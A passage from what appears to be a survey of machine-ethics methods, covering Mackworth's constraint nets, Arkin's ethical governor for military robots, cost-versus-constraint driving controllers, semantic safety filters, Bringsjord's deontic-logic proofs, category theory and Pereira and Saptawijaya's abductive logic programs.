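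Mackworth proposed to give up the assumptions and keep the constraints. In an earlier paper, Mackworth described a framework called Constraint Nets, which models a robot and its environment as two coupled systems, each of which changes the other. A constraint in this framework is a condition that the robot has to keep meeting, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. For a robot kicking a ball, it might be:

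FootPosition(*t*) = BallPosition(*t*)

At most moments *t* the equation is false, because the foot is somewhere else. The robot satisfies the constraint if the system of leg, ball, field and controller always moves towards states in which the equation holds, and returns to them soon enough after a disturbance. Mathematicians call such a set of states an attractor. The controller must account for how fast the ball is moving and how wet the grass is, but nobody has to list the leg's movements in advance.

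Pinar Muyan-Özçelik, working with Mackworth, built a robot on these lines that finds, follows and kicks a ball. It has a camera on a movable neck, and its base can drive only in the direction it faces. The specification consists of four constraints, in order of priority:

1. The ball is in the camera image.
2. The ball is in the center of the image.
3. The base faces the same way as the camera.
4. The robot is at the ball.

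Each constraint has its own small program, which sends commands to the motors until the constraint holds. When two programs need the same motor, the one for the higher-priority constraint gets it. When they need different motors, both can run. If someone kicks the ball out of view while the robot is driving towards it, the first constraint fails and the robot goes back to searching. Searching, turning, chasing and kicking all result from the four constraints and their order. Mackworth reports that the robot always kicked the ball eventually, using the same controller in simulation and in a wide variety of real tests. He could also prove, for certain circumstances, that it would.

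None of these constraints is ethical. Mackworth connects them with ethics by complaining that people who debate codes for robots, including Asimov's laws, assume technical abilities that nobody has. Requiring a robot to obey a law is of little use if engineers can't find out whether it will. He therefore asks for a language that describes the robot and its surroundings, a language that specifies how it should behave, and a method of checking the robot against the specification. The chapter *Architectures and Ethics for Robots* (2011) presents constraint satisfaction as a way to put "a firmer technical foundation" under such codes. Mackworth thinks engineers need guarantees with a small, known margin of error, since he doesn't expect complete certainty about real robots. He and Robert St-Aubin extended Constraint Nets to include probabilities.

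The approach would suit many of a care robot's physical movements. Its designers could rank keeping clear of the patient first, holding the cup level second and reaching the bedside third. If the patient suddenly put out an arm, the robot would back away and then carry on. Broad duties are harder to handle this way. If the highest constraint were that no human comes to harm, it might never be fully satisfied, because somebody is always at risk of something, and the robot would keep every motor that could help committed to it. Moor saw the same problem in Asimov's First Law.

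Designers also have to turn a principle into constraints. In 2007, Matteo Turilli proposed ethical protocols for doing this. He translates a principle such as privacy into requirements on a system's individual operations, using a camera phone as his example.

### The ethical governor

The best-known attempt to control a robot with ethical constraints is the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed for military robots. Arkin wanted to test the hypothesis that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers, and the US Army Research Office funded his work. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits.

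*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the governor as a component added between the robot's controller and its actuators, an example of serial coupling. When the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor either allows it or replaces it with a harmless one, which may be doing nothing. It also notifies the operator and the robot's planning system of any constraint the proposed action would have violated.

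Its constraints come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a military's own instructions on when its forces may use force. Forbidding constraints describe conditions under which the robot must not fire. Obligating constraints describe conditions under which the mission requires it to. Each has a logical form that the program can evaluate and a description in ordinary language for the operator. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, applies when both of these statements are true:

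TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" here means that the robot has identified the target as a legitimate one. A separate part of the governor turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements of this kind and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action. Provided that people have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and that there is a military need, the governor's decision has this form:

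fire only if *D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *P*

*D* means that the robot has identified the target with sufficient certainty. Every forbidding condition *F* must be false, and at least one obligating condition *O* must be true. *P* means that the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military value of the target. To establish *P*, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little other damage as possible.

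A single prohibition is therefore enough to stop an attack, whatever the mission requires. Even when obliged to attack, the robot holds fire if no proportionate attack is possible. Arkin and his colleagues describe the prohibitions as inviolable and the proportionality calculation as utilitarian, so the governor combines hard constraints with optimization.

Arkin's group tested a prototype on a simulated drone whose controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery. The soldiers were legitimate targets inside the mission area, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack and reported the reason.

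In the other scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition covered the convoy, and an obligating constraint required the drone to engage enemy convoys, so the governor searched for a way to attack. The group had invented statistics for each weapon, such as a 20% chance that a Hellfire missile would stop a small convoy and a 90% chance for a 500-pound bomb. A table, also with invented values, set the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, and found one from which the 500-pound bomb would spare both. It permitted the attack even though the people in the taxi might have died.

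A prohibition protected the hospital, but only a limit on harm protected the people in the taxi, and the table allowed a small amount of harm at this level of necessity. That follows the laws of war as Arkin reads them, which accept some unintended civilian deaths. Still, whoever filled in the table had decided in advance how much risk to bystanders was acceptable.

The simulations show that the governor applied its constraints as intended when its information was correct. They don't test the hypothesis about soldiers, since no soldiers took part and the simulated drone recognized its targets correctly.

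### What the robot can perceive

Many critics think the main problem is establishing the facts. Noel Sharkey argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that sensors might be able to detect that something is human, but not much else. Laboratories had systems that could recognize a still face, but he doubted they would be much use from the air or with moving targets. He pointed out that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

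Image recognition has improved a great deal since he wrote, but the governor's constraints require more than recognizing objects. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier trying to surrender. All three can look the same from above, and the difference depends partly on what the man intends.

Arkin's group conceded much of this. They wrote that accurate identification of targets is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations" and that their research assumes it will become possible. Arkin expects machines to overtake people eventually because they process information faster, have a wider range of sensors and can combine data from many vantage points. This seems plausible for hospitals and cemeteries, which are on maps, but more viewpoints would help less in judging whether a man is surrendering.

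The governor also forbids the robot to fire when it is not certain enough about a target, though the robot can move to get a better view. This is a sensible default, but setting the threshold is hard when civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time about both fighters and civilians, and it classifies 1,000 people, 10 of whom are fighters. It will flag about 59 people as fighters, about 50 of them civilians. A well-calibrated system would take these proportions into account and assign low certainty to nearly everyone it flagged. The governor would then hardly ever permit an attack, which would protect civilians but make the weapon much less useful to an army.

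The governor requires positive evidence that the target is legitimate, but it also seems to require positive evidence before it applies a prohibition. If the robot fails to notice a nearby hospital, the governor will have no statement that the hospital is there, and nothing will trigger the prohibition. It therefore guards much less well against missing information about the surroundings than about the target.

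Arkin's other reply is to limit where such weapons operate. In a published exchange on autonomous weapons, he recommended them only for specialized missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarized zone, and for high-intensity wars between states. He calls the standard for the specialized missions "bounded morality", since the robot only has to behave well in the situations it was designed for. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, agrees that narrow limits may make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from others. But he objects to Arkin's argument that using the weapons would be ethical as long as they did better than people, because it assumes a broadly consequentialist view of ethics that others can reject.

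The restriction is a better answer to Sharkey than the prediction about sensors, because engineers could test it now for a particular place and task. It also removes much of the need for a governor. For example, if everyone inside a fence is known to be an intruder, the robot has few ethical distinctions left to make.

Arkin has been cautious about the hypothesis. According to a summary of his *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014), it remains to be seen how far such robots can match soldiers in following humanitarian law. He also told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received "little or no feedback" from the Defense Department on whether it would use the architecture.

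### Constraints and costs on the road

The taxi and the hospital raise a question that every designer of such a system has to answer, which is what to treat as a constraint and what as a cost. Sarah Thornton, Selina Pan, Stephen Erlien and Christian Gerdes (2017) made this choice explicit for automated driving in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. In their controller, some ethical considerations become constraints on the car's motion, and others become costs that it tries to keep low. In general form, such a controller repeatedly solves this problem:

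minimize Σ *w*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ(*u*) subject to *g*ⱼ(*u*) ≤ 0 for every *j*

Here *u* is a planned sequence of control commands. The *c*ᵢ are costs, such as discomfort for the passengers or distance from the intended path, and each *g*ⱼ is a limit that the plan must stay within.

The choice between a hard constraint and a penalty matters when, for example, a delivery van blocks a lane and a car can pass only by illegally crossing a solid line. If the line is a hard constraint, the car waits until the van leaves, perhaps for an hour. Suppose instead that crossing the line adds a penalty of 6 and every ten seconds of delay adds 1, while a hard constraint keeps the car clear of oncoming traffic. If the controller predicts that the van will stay for more than a minute, the car crosses as soon as the other lane is free. Most drivers would do much the same. But the law doesn't specify how much delay justifies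 crossing a solid line, so the engineers have to choose the penalties themselves.

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists the controller among both systems based on traffic laws and virtue-based ones. The second category may suit a set of equations partly because the weights can reflect something like a character or a role. For example, an ambulance with a patient on board could reasonably have a higher weight on delay than a taxi, and a school bus a higher one on comfort.

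### Constraints from the meaning of a scene

In all the systems described so far, people wrote the constraints before the robot started. No one can write constraints for every object in a home. A robot that avoids every collision might still carry a full cup of water over an open laptop, because collision rules don't forbid it.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, by Lukas Brunke and colleagues (2025), describes a program that derives such constraints from the scene. The robot builds a three-dimensional map of its surroundings and labels the objects in it. A large language model identifies which conditions would be unsafe, given what the robot is holding. If it is holding a cup of water, these might include tilting the cup or holding it above a laptop. A "semantic safety filter" translates the conditions into limits on motion and checks every command against both these limits and the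 usual ones that prevent collisions.

The filter relies on a technique from control engineering called a control barrier function. Let *h* be the distance between the cup and the space above the laptop. The filter chooses the command *u* that is closest to the original command *u*₀ and satisfies a limit on how quickly *h* may shrink:

minimize ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

If α is 1 per second, the cup may approach the forbidden space at up to 40 centimeters per second when it is 40 centimeters away, and at up to 10 centimeters per second when it is 10 centimeters away. At the edge, it may not move any closer. The robot therefore slows down smoothly and can still move sideways around the laptop.

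Brunke and his colleagues demonstrated the filter on a real robot arm. In some tests a person steered the arm, and in others, held in a real kitchen, a learned policy controlled it. The filter enforced constraints that ordinary collision avoidance lacks. A language model supplied them, which is an advance on the governor, whose list of landmarks and hospitals came from people. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the constraints the model supplies and the objects on the map. If the model omits the constraint that a knife should stay away from a child, the filter won't prevent the knife from getting close. Demonstrations can't establish how often that would happen. The examples also concern safety more than ethics, since no duty conflicts with keeping water away from a laptop.

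### Narayanan's two charges

Narayanan argues that constraint satisfaction, as a method for machine ethics, assumes full observability, which causes trouble when knowledge is partial, vague or uncertain. He also thinks it is hard to apply to dilemmas, because their constraints conflict. Both criticisms hold for the first version of the care robot's evening.

The criticism about observability doesn't apply to Mackworth's framework. He lists a fully observable, closed world among the assumptions he wants to abandon, and his soccer robot often can't see the ball. The robot's highest-priority constraint is that the ball should be in the image, so when it lacks the information it needs, it seeks that information first. A designer could do the same for the care robot by ranking "find out whether she is allergic" above "give the medicine".

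This works because the robot can tell that the ball is missing. A drone that has overlooked a hospital can't tell that it has made a mistake, and neither can a kitchen robot whose map labels a laptop as a tray. Adding probabilities helps if the robot estimates its own uncertainty well. The charge is wrong about the method but right about many of the constraints people would like to give a robot, because they mention things like surrender and consent that the robot can't reliably detect.

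The objection about dilemmas applies only if every constraint is hard. With ranked or weighted constraints, a program can return an answer whenever some action is physically possible. In Narayanan's example, a car must hit either a cyclist or a mother and child on the pavement. If the highest constraint is not to hit anyone and the next is to stay off the pavement, both options violate the first, so the program chooses by the second and the car hits the cyclist. A weighted program that assigns a penalty of 10 for each person hit and 3 for leaving the road also chooses the cyclist, for a total penalty of 10 rather than 23.

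The two programs agree here by luck. If there are two cyclists ahead and one pedestrian on the pavement, the ranked program stays in its lane and hits both cyclists. The weighted one swerves and hits the pedestrian, because swerving has a penalty of 13 and staying has a penalty of 20. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades, but here the outcome depends on whether an engineer chose ranks or weights, a choice that may have been made for unrelated reasons. The weighted version also counts against Narayanan's claim that constraint satisfaction is a form of deontology, since it judges both options by their consequences.

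He could still say that such a program resolves a dilemma without recognizing that it is in one. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (2024), a study of planning under ethical norms, supports a version of this. It concludes that an agent whose task conflicts with its norms needs metacognition, meaning it must reason about its own goals and planning. How much knowledge and computation this requires depends on the agent's ethical framework. The care robot's designers might, for example, have it notice that every option violates something important and ask the patient, before she goes to bed, whether she would mind being woken.

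Arkin's governor avoids dilemmas differently, by doing nothing when its constraints conflict. This is usually the right default for a weapon because holding fire rarely wrongs anyone. But a car at 60 miles an hour can't safely default to doing nothing, and neither can the care robot, whose patient would miss her dose.

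## Deductive logic and category theory in Bringsjord's work

Arkin's governor needs evidence before it applies a prohibition. Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, would reverse this default by letting robots act only after they have proved that the action is permitted. Such a proof needs a formal language for permission and duty, which philosophers have been developing since the 1950s.

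### Deontic logic

Ordinary logic joins statements with symbols such as ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"). Deontic logic adds operators for duty. Ought(*p*) means that *p* ought to be the case, and two more operators follow from it:

Forbidden(*p*) = Ought(¬*p*)

Permitted(*p*) = ¬Ought(¬*p*)

An action is therefore permitted if there is no duty to refrain from it. The textbook version, standard deontic logic, takes over all the truths of ordinary logic and adds two axioms:

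- Ought(*p* → *q*) → (Ought(*p*) → Ought(*q*))
- Ought(*p*) → ¬Ought(¬*p*)

The second axiom means that duties never conflict. There are also two rules of inference. From *p* and *p* → *q*, one may infer *q*, and if *p* is provable from logic alone, one may infer Ought(*p*).

Suppose the care robot's code requires it to call the nurse after a refused dose (*c*). The code also has the rule that, if the robot calls, it ought to report the refusal truthfully (*r*). A program can then reason as follows:

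1. Ought(*c*), from the code
2. Ought(*c* → *r*), from the code
3. Ought(*c*) → Ought(*r*), from line 2 and the first axiom
4. Ought(*r*), from lines 1 and 3
5. ¬Ought(¬*r*), from line 4 and the second axiom

Line 5 is the definition of Permitted(*r*), so the robot may make its report. Nobody had to write that permission into the code.

Standard deontic logic doesn't specify who has a duty. For example, "It ought to be that the patient gets her medicine" leaves open whether the robot, the nurse or the daughter has to bring it. Bringsjord therefore uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty published in 2001. It has one operator for "this agent sees to it that *p*" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that *p*".

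*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes deontic logics as suitable for codes of permissions and prohibitions but not for consequentialist ethics. This description is fair for standard deontic logic but fits Horty's logic less well, because in his utilitarian formulation an agent's duties depend on the value of the outcomes.

### A proof before every action

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, asked how people could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would behave well. In the slides for a talk that year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord wrote, "If these robots behave immorally, we are killed, or worse." The paper proposes that robots should perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic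 logic", and should perform every relevant action that is obligatory, except where obligations tie or conflict. Without the second requirement, a robot that never moved might count as perfectly ethical.

Before the robot can prove anything, people must choose an ethical code and translate it from English into formulas. They define the concepts the code relies on, such as medicines, patients and surgical procedures, and add general truths, for example about the order of events in time. Finally, they describe the particular hospital, down to its floor plan. An automated theorem prover then searches for a proof that a proposed action is permitted. If it can't determine whether the action is permitted, the robot suspends the action and people work out the answer with an interactive reasoning program.

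Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of ethical theory open. A hospital could mix theories, with a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and an absolute duty about mercy killing. They want proofs written in natural deduction, a style that resembles the way mathematicians argue, because most automated provers produce proofs that hardly anyone can read.

Their main argument for using logic is that an engineer with a proof that a robot will behave as specified can trust it without extrapolating from trials. Even a thousand trials in which the robot behaved well would not make her certain about the next one. They also point out that ethicists already work by stating principles and drawing conclusions from them. Many do, though particularists would reject this as a description of moral judgement.

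### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and his colleagues illustrate the method with an intensive care unit in 2020, which was fourteen years away when they wrote. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but regaining her strength. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in severe pain and needs a very expensive drug. R1 could switch off H1's life support without human authorization, to provide organs for five people who would otherwise soon die. R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money.

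Four ethical codes are candidates for governing the robots. J is a harsh utilitarian code, and O is closer to common sense. J* and O* extend J and O to cover both robots. For each code, the prover checks whether it follows that both patients get proper care.

| Code | R1 and the life support | R2 and the drug | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | ought to switch it off | no instruction | no |
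| J* | ought to switch it off | ought to delay it | no |
| O | no instruction | ought not to delay it | no |
| O* | ought not to switch it off | ought not to delay it | yes |

The proof for O* is short. O* includes O, so R2 ought not to delay the drug. O* adds that R1 ought not to switch off the life support. If both robots do what they ought, H1 stays alive and H2 gets her drug, which is the outcome the designers ranked highest.

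To get from what the robots ought to do to what they will do, Bringsjord and his colleagues have to assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent when an agent ought to see to it that it ought to see to something. The codes contain only ordinary obligations, and people working with an interactive program have to establish that these are stringent, so the prover does not complete the argument on its own.

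The three negative answers also have different causes. J rules out the best outcome because R1 switches off the life support. O leaves that outcome possible, since it ensures that H2 gets her drug but doesn't determine whether H1 lives or dies. A hospital manager who saw only "no" would need to run another query to find out whether the code was harmful or merely incomplete.

Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord had already implemented the logic in software and run the example, though its robots and patients existed only as symbols. The paper explains how readers can check the reasoning with an ordinary theorem prover by rewriting the deontic operators as functions. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) mentions the same example in connection with Hyper, another prover that can handle deontic logic once it has been translated.

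Most of the ethics in this example is in the codes and the ranking of outcomes, which people supplied. The prover shows which code leads to the result its users already want. The ranking ignores the five patients who need organs. A harsh utilitarian would count them, and might rank the outcome where both robots carry out their grim instructions above the other three. The same procedure would then select J*.

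That is still useful. The gap in O is obvious when O contains a single rule, but a real hospital's code might have hundreds, written by different committees. A prover could find a patient whom no rule protects.

### What the proof covers

When the prover finds a proof, the permission follows from the code and the stored facts, provided the prover works correctly. The proof doesn't show that the code is good, so a robot with a cruel code will reliably act cruelly. Bringsjord and his colleagues accept that their method is useless where people can't formulate a code, and they recommend keeping robots out of life-or-death situations where nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

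The facts a robot reasons from can also be wrong. Suppose the code permits R1 to switch off the ventilator once H1 can breathe unaided, and a loose sensor wrongly indicates that she can. R1 can then give a valid proof that switching it off is permitted, and H1 may die as a result. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* raises this problem for ethical reasoners in general, but it especially weakens the argument about trust. Engineers have to establish empirically whether a sensor is reliable, using the kind of testing that Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted to improve on.

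Bringsjord's group has since worked on this problem. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2023) describes automated reasoners that construct and assess arguments whose conclusions may be likely rather than certain. The group tried them in simulations involving a robot called PERI.2. A robot that reasons this way can allow for a faulty sensor, but it loses the certainty that made proofs attractive.

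Time is another problem. In Horty's logic, as axiomatized, a computer can always work out whether a formula follows. But Bringsjord and his colleagues expected realistic codes to need richer logics, which they would translate into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Asimov's First Law already needs more than the hospital example does, because it covers every robot, every human and every possible injury. No program can always detect that a first-order formula has no proof, so a prover may search forever.

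Bringsjord and his colleagues were optimistic about speed. They estimated that a robot would need at most about four million formulas, and wrote that provers could already handle that many quickly enough once engineers knew the domain. This may be true for a hospital's paperwork, but for a robot holding up a falling patient, someone has to set a time limit and decide what the robot does when it expires. If the robot treats any action it hasn't proved permitted as forbidden, it will either let go of the patient or freeze, depending on which of these counts as an action.

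A proof also doesn't help if other software can move the robot without one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that ethical control will be "dangerously brittle" at best unless engineers build it into the operating system. This is the strictest form of Narayanan's serial coupling, in which every command to the motors must pass through the ethical reasoner.

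### When somebody has already done wrong

Bringsjord and his colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty. Their two requirements describe robots that never do wrong, but these robots will work with people who do. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic breaks down in such situations. In the hospital version of his paradox, Jones is a surgeon, *s* means that he performs life-saving surgery, and *t* means that he tells the patient he is going to:

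1. Ought(*s*): Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. Ought(*s* → *t*): It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will.
3. ¬*s* → Ought(¬*t*): If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he will.
4. ¬*s*: He doesn't perform it.

These four statements could easily all be true. But lines 1 and 2 give Ought(*t*), by the same steps as in the care robot's derivation, and lines 3 and 4 give Ought(¬*t*). By the second axiom, these can't both hold, so the logic contains a contradiction.

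In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. After one surgeon's lapse, a robot that stored these four statements could therefore prove that every action is permitted, including switching off H1's life support.

Rewriting line 3 as Ought(¬*s* → ¬*t*), to match line 2, removes the contradiction but doesn't help much. The new formula already follows from line 1, and so does Ought(¬*s* → *t*), which seems to be the opposite recommendation. Neither formula gives Jones any guidance now that he has failed to operate.

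Many later logicians use conditional obligations instead. Ought(*q* | *p*) means that *q* ought to be the case given *p*. One way to define it is to rank all possible situations and look only at those where *p* is true. If *q* is true in the best of them, the conditional obligation holds. For Jones, the ranking might be:

1. He operates and tells the patient.
2. He operates without telling her.
3. He neither operates nor tells her that he will.
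4. He tells her that he will operate and then doesn't.

The first situation is the best overall, so he ought to operate and tell her. If he doesn't operate, the third is the best of those remaining, so in that case he ought not to tell her. The two obligations no longer contradict each other because they apply under different conditions. The drawback is that someone has to rank the bad situations as well as describe the ideal one, which means deciding beforehand how a robot should respond to each kind of wrongdoing.

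In 2006 Bringsjord and his colleagues were still trying to adapt and mechanize logics that can handle such cases. Other researchers have built tools for comparing these logics. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) mentions a workbench, then in development, for experiments with deontic logics that resist paradoxes like Chisholm's. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for designing and testing ethical and legal theories on a computer. It encodes different logics inside one very expressive logic, so that existing provers can work with all of them. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) applies this technique to the philosopher Alan Gewirth's theory, which tries to derive respect for other people's rights from what every agent must claim for itself. This work goes far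 beyond the four codes in the hospital, but its tools are for people who design ethical theories and are not yet ready for use in a hospital robot.

### Category theory and reasoning about logics

A robot might need one logic for rules about medicines and another for cases where somebody has broken a rule. Bringsjord hoped the robot could learn to reason about the logics themselves. He took the idea from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that sophisticated human thinking goes beyond a single logical system. *Piagetian Roboethics via Category Theory* (2011) proposes robots that reason "over, rather than merely in, logical systems", and uses category theory to describe how such systems are related.

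A category consists of objects and arrows that run from one object to another. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. When three or more arrows are composed, their grouping does not affect the result. Each object has an identity arrow to itself, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged.

In a small example, the objects are the places where a pill can be: the cabinet, the tray and the patient's hand. The arrow *f*, from cabinet to tray, is the robot fetching the pill. The arrow *g*, from tray to hand, is the robot handing it over. Their composite, written *g* ∘ *f*, takes the pill from cabinet to hand. The identity arrow for the tray leaves the pill where it is.

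A functor is a mapping from one category to another that preserves this structure. It takes objects to objects, arrows to arrows and identities to identities, and for every pair of composable arrows:

F(*g* ∘ *f*) = F(*g*) ∘ F(*f*)

For example, the second category could have a single object, with numbers of minutes as its arrows and addition as composition. If fetching the pill takes two minutes and handing it over takes three, a functor that records durations must assign five minutes to the whole delivery.

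A logic can also be treated as a category. Its objects are formulas, and an arrow from one formula to another is a proof of the second from the first. In the care robot's derivation, the rule about truthful reports gives an arrow from Ought(*c*) to Ought(*r*), and another arrow runs from Ought(*r*) to Permitted(*r*). Composing them gives a proof of Permitted(*r*) from Ought(*c*).

A functor between two logics translates the formulas and proofs of one into formulas and proofs of the other. Suppose one hospital's logic has Permitted as a basic symbol and another's has only Ought. A functor can replace every Permitted(*p*) with ¬Ought(¬*p*) and convert the proofs to match. A robot that moved from the first hospital to the second could keep what it had proved.

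This is elegant, but it doesn't tell the robot which logic to use. Suppose the robot detects the contradiction in Jones's case and tries to switch to conditional obligations. The obvious functor turns each Ought(*p*) into an obligation that holds under any circumstances. Because a functor preserves proofs, it also carries over the proof of the contradiction. To avoid the contradiction, the robot has to retranslate the English sentence about not telling the patient as Ought(¬*t* | ¬*s*). It would need some other standard to recognize that this translation is better.

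The chapter introduces "an approach to, rather than the final results of," a research program. The clearest evidence of working software is a doctoral dissertation that Bringsjord supervised, Taylor's *An Exploration in Fluid Logics* (2014). Taylor complained that AI research often produces "mechanical savants", which solve one problem very well and are useless for any other. He designed a programming language in which proofs are arrows, and used it to encode several logics and the mappings between them. One mapping converts axiomatic proofs into natural-deduction proofs.

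Taylor studied reasoning in general, and his main examples are versions of propositional logic, which has no symbol for duty. So he built part of what is needed to relate logics to one another, but a robot that chooses its own ethical logic in a real hospital is still a proposal.

Few researchers seem to have taken this use of category theory further. Peterson comes closest in *How to Act?*, where he applies a family of logics based on category theory to conflicting obligations. More recent work uses category theory in AI for other purposes. In *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Supporting Categorical Semantics*, Wojtowicz (2025) develops algorithms for agents that reason about objects with more structure than sets. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) describes projects in the Safeguarded AI research program, including one on a language for specifying systems and one on bounding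 the behavior of systems whose workings are hidden. Such methods might one day help engineers check a robot against an ethical code, though that is not the purpose of these projects.

### Proving it beforehand

Bringsjord's robot looks for a proof before each action. Engineers can instead use formal verification to prove, before they deploy a robot, that its decision program will always follow its ethical policy. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied this method to machine ethics in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. Their agent has a ranked list of ethical principles. If every available plan is ethically objectionable, it picks the plan that violates the ranking least.

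Suppose a pilotless aircraft loses power and might come down on a crowded beach, a barn or a closed road. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, then damage to property, then breaking the rules of the air. The aircraft should therefore choose the road if it can, then the barn, and the beach only as a last resort. A program called a model checker can go through all eight combinations of available sites and confirm that the aircraft never chooses the beach when it believes it can reach another site.

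This deals with two of the difficulties in Bringsjord's method. The slow search for a proof takes place in the laboratory, and the aircraft can choose an action even when every option is wrong. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no condition, and twenty conditions already give more than a million. Dennis and her colleagues therefore verify only the part of the system that makes decisions. Their proofs also cover only how the agent acts on its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true, so it will follow its policy and land on the crowded beach if it mistakes it for an empty one.

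The two approaches are compatible, and their leading advocates, Dennis and Bringsjord, wrote *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* with two colleagues (Nallur et al., 2023). Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have also formalized the doctrine of double effect, a principle about harmful side effects.

Priya T.V. and Shrisha Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine the operators for duty with operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually". In a logic like this, a designer can require that whenever a patient refuses a dose, the robot eventually reports it:

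Ought(always(refused → eventually(reported)))

Priya and Rao used their logic to examine two existing systems: a loan repayment predictor and COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They wrote fairness requirements as formulas and had a theorem prover check whether the systems met them. Both failed some of the requirements.

Neither program reasons about ethics, so this is closer to an audit than to machine ethics. The result also depends heavily on which requirements people choose. Statisticians have shown that some plausible definitions of fairness can't all be met when reoffending rates differ between groups. A prover can establish that COMPAS violates one of these definitions, but a court still has to decide whether that definition is the one that matters.

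## Abductive logic in Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs

Bringsjord's prover searches for a proof that a proposed action is permitted. A robot may also have to find possible actions and work out the side effects of each. Luís Moniz Pereira, of the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and Ari Saptawijaya, of the Universitas Indonesia, wrote programs that do this for a set of trolley problems. They used abduction, or reasoning back from a goal or an observation to assumptions that would bring it about or explain it.

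### Logic programs and abduction

A logic program is a list of facts and rules. Suppose the care robot's patient has refused her pill late in the evening, and the robot has to let the nurse know. Its program might have four lines:

1. night
2. nurse informed ← phone call
3. nurse informed ← text message AND NOT network down
4. patient woken ← phone call AND night

Line 1 is a fact. The others are rules, in which the arrow means "if". Line 4 is there because the robot would have to speak aloud in the patient's room. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats "network down" as false because no fact or rule in the program implies it.

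Asked whether the nurse is informed, this program answers no, because no line states that the robot has phoned or sent a message. For abduction, the programmer also lists abducibles, which are statements the program may assume without proof, in this case "phone call" and "text message". Given the goal "nurse informed", the program works backwards through the rules and finds that either assumption would achieve it.

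The programmer can then add an integrity constraint, which is a hard constraint written as a rule:

false ← patient woken

A phone call leads through line 4 to a woken patient, so the program discards that option and the robot sends a message.

Abduction can find explanations in the same way. Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* gives the example of a closed library. It may be the weekend, or it may be a weekday when the librarians are on strike. A constraint that the city allows renovations only at weekends rules out a third explanation, that the library is being renovated on a weekday.

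*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* recommends such programs for ethical reasoners partly because a machine using them can explain the causes of its decision.

### Looking ahead

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, used a system called ACORDA, which looks ahead to the possible results of an action before choosing it. For a moral decision, it goes through four steps:

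1. It generates the available actions. Throwing a switch, for example, is available only if there is a side track.
2. It derives the consequences of each action from the facts and rules. An action and its consequences make up a scenario.
3. It discards every scenario that breaks an integrity constraint.
4. It ranks the remaining scenarios by preferences over their outcomes, such as fewer deaths.

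If the program lacks the information to rank the scenarios, the design allows it to query an "oracle", which may be a sensor or another program. It then repeats the process, since the answers may rule out some actions and suggest others.

In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira (2015) describe the constraints as the deontological part of the procedure and the preferences as the utilitarian part. Arkin's governor combines the two in much the same way.

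### The doctrine of double effect

The constraint in the trolley programs comes from the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defense. It applies to actions that have both a good and a bad effect. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, list four conditions that such an action must meet:

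- The action itself is good or morally indifferent.
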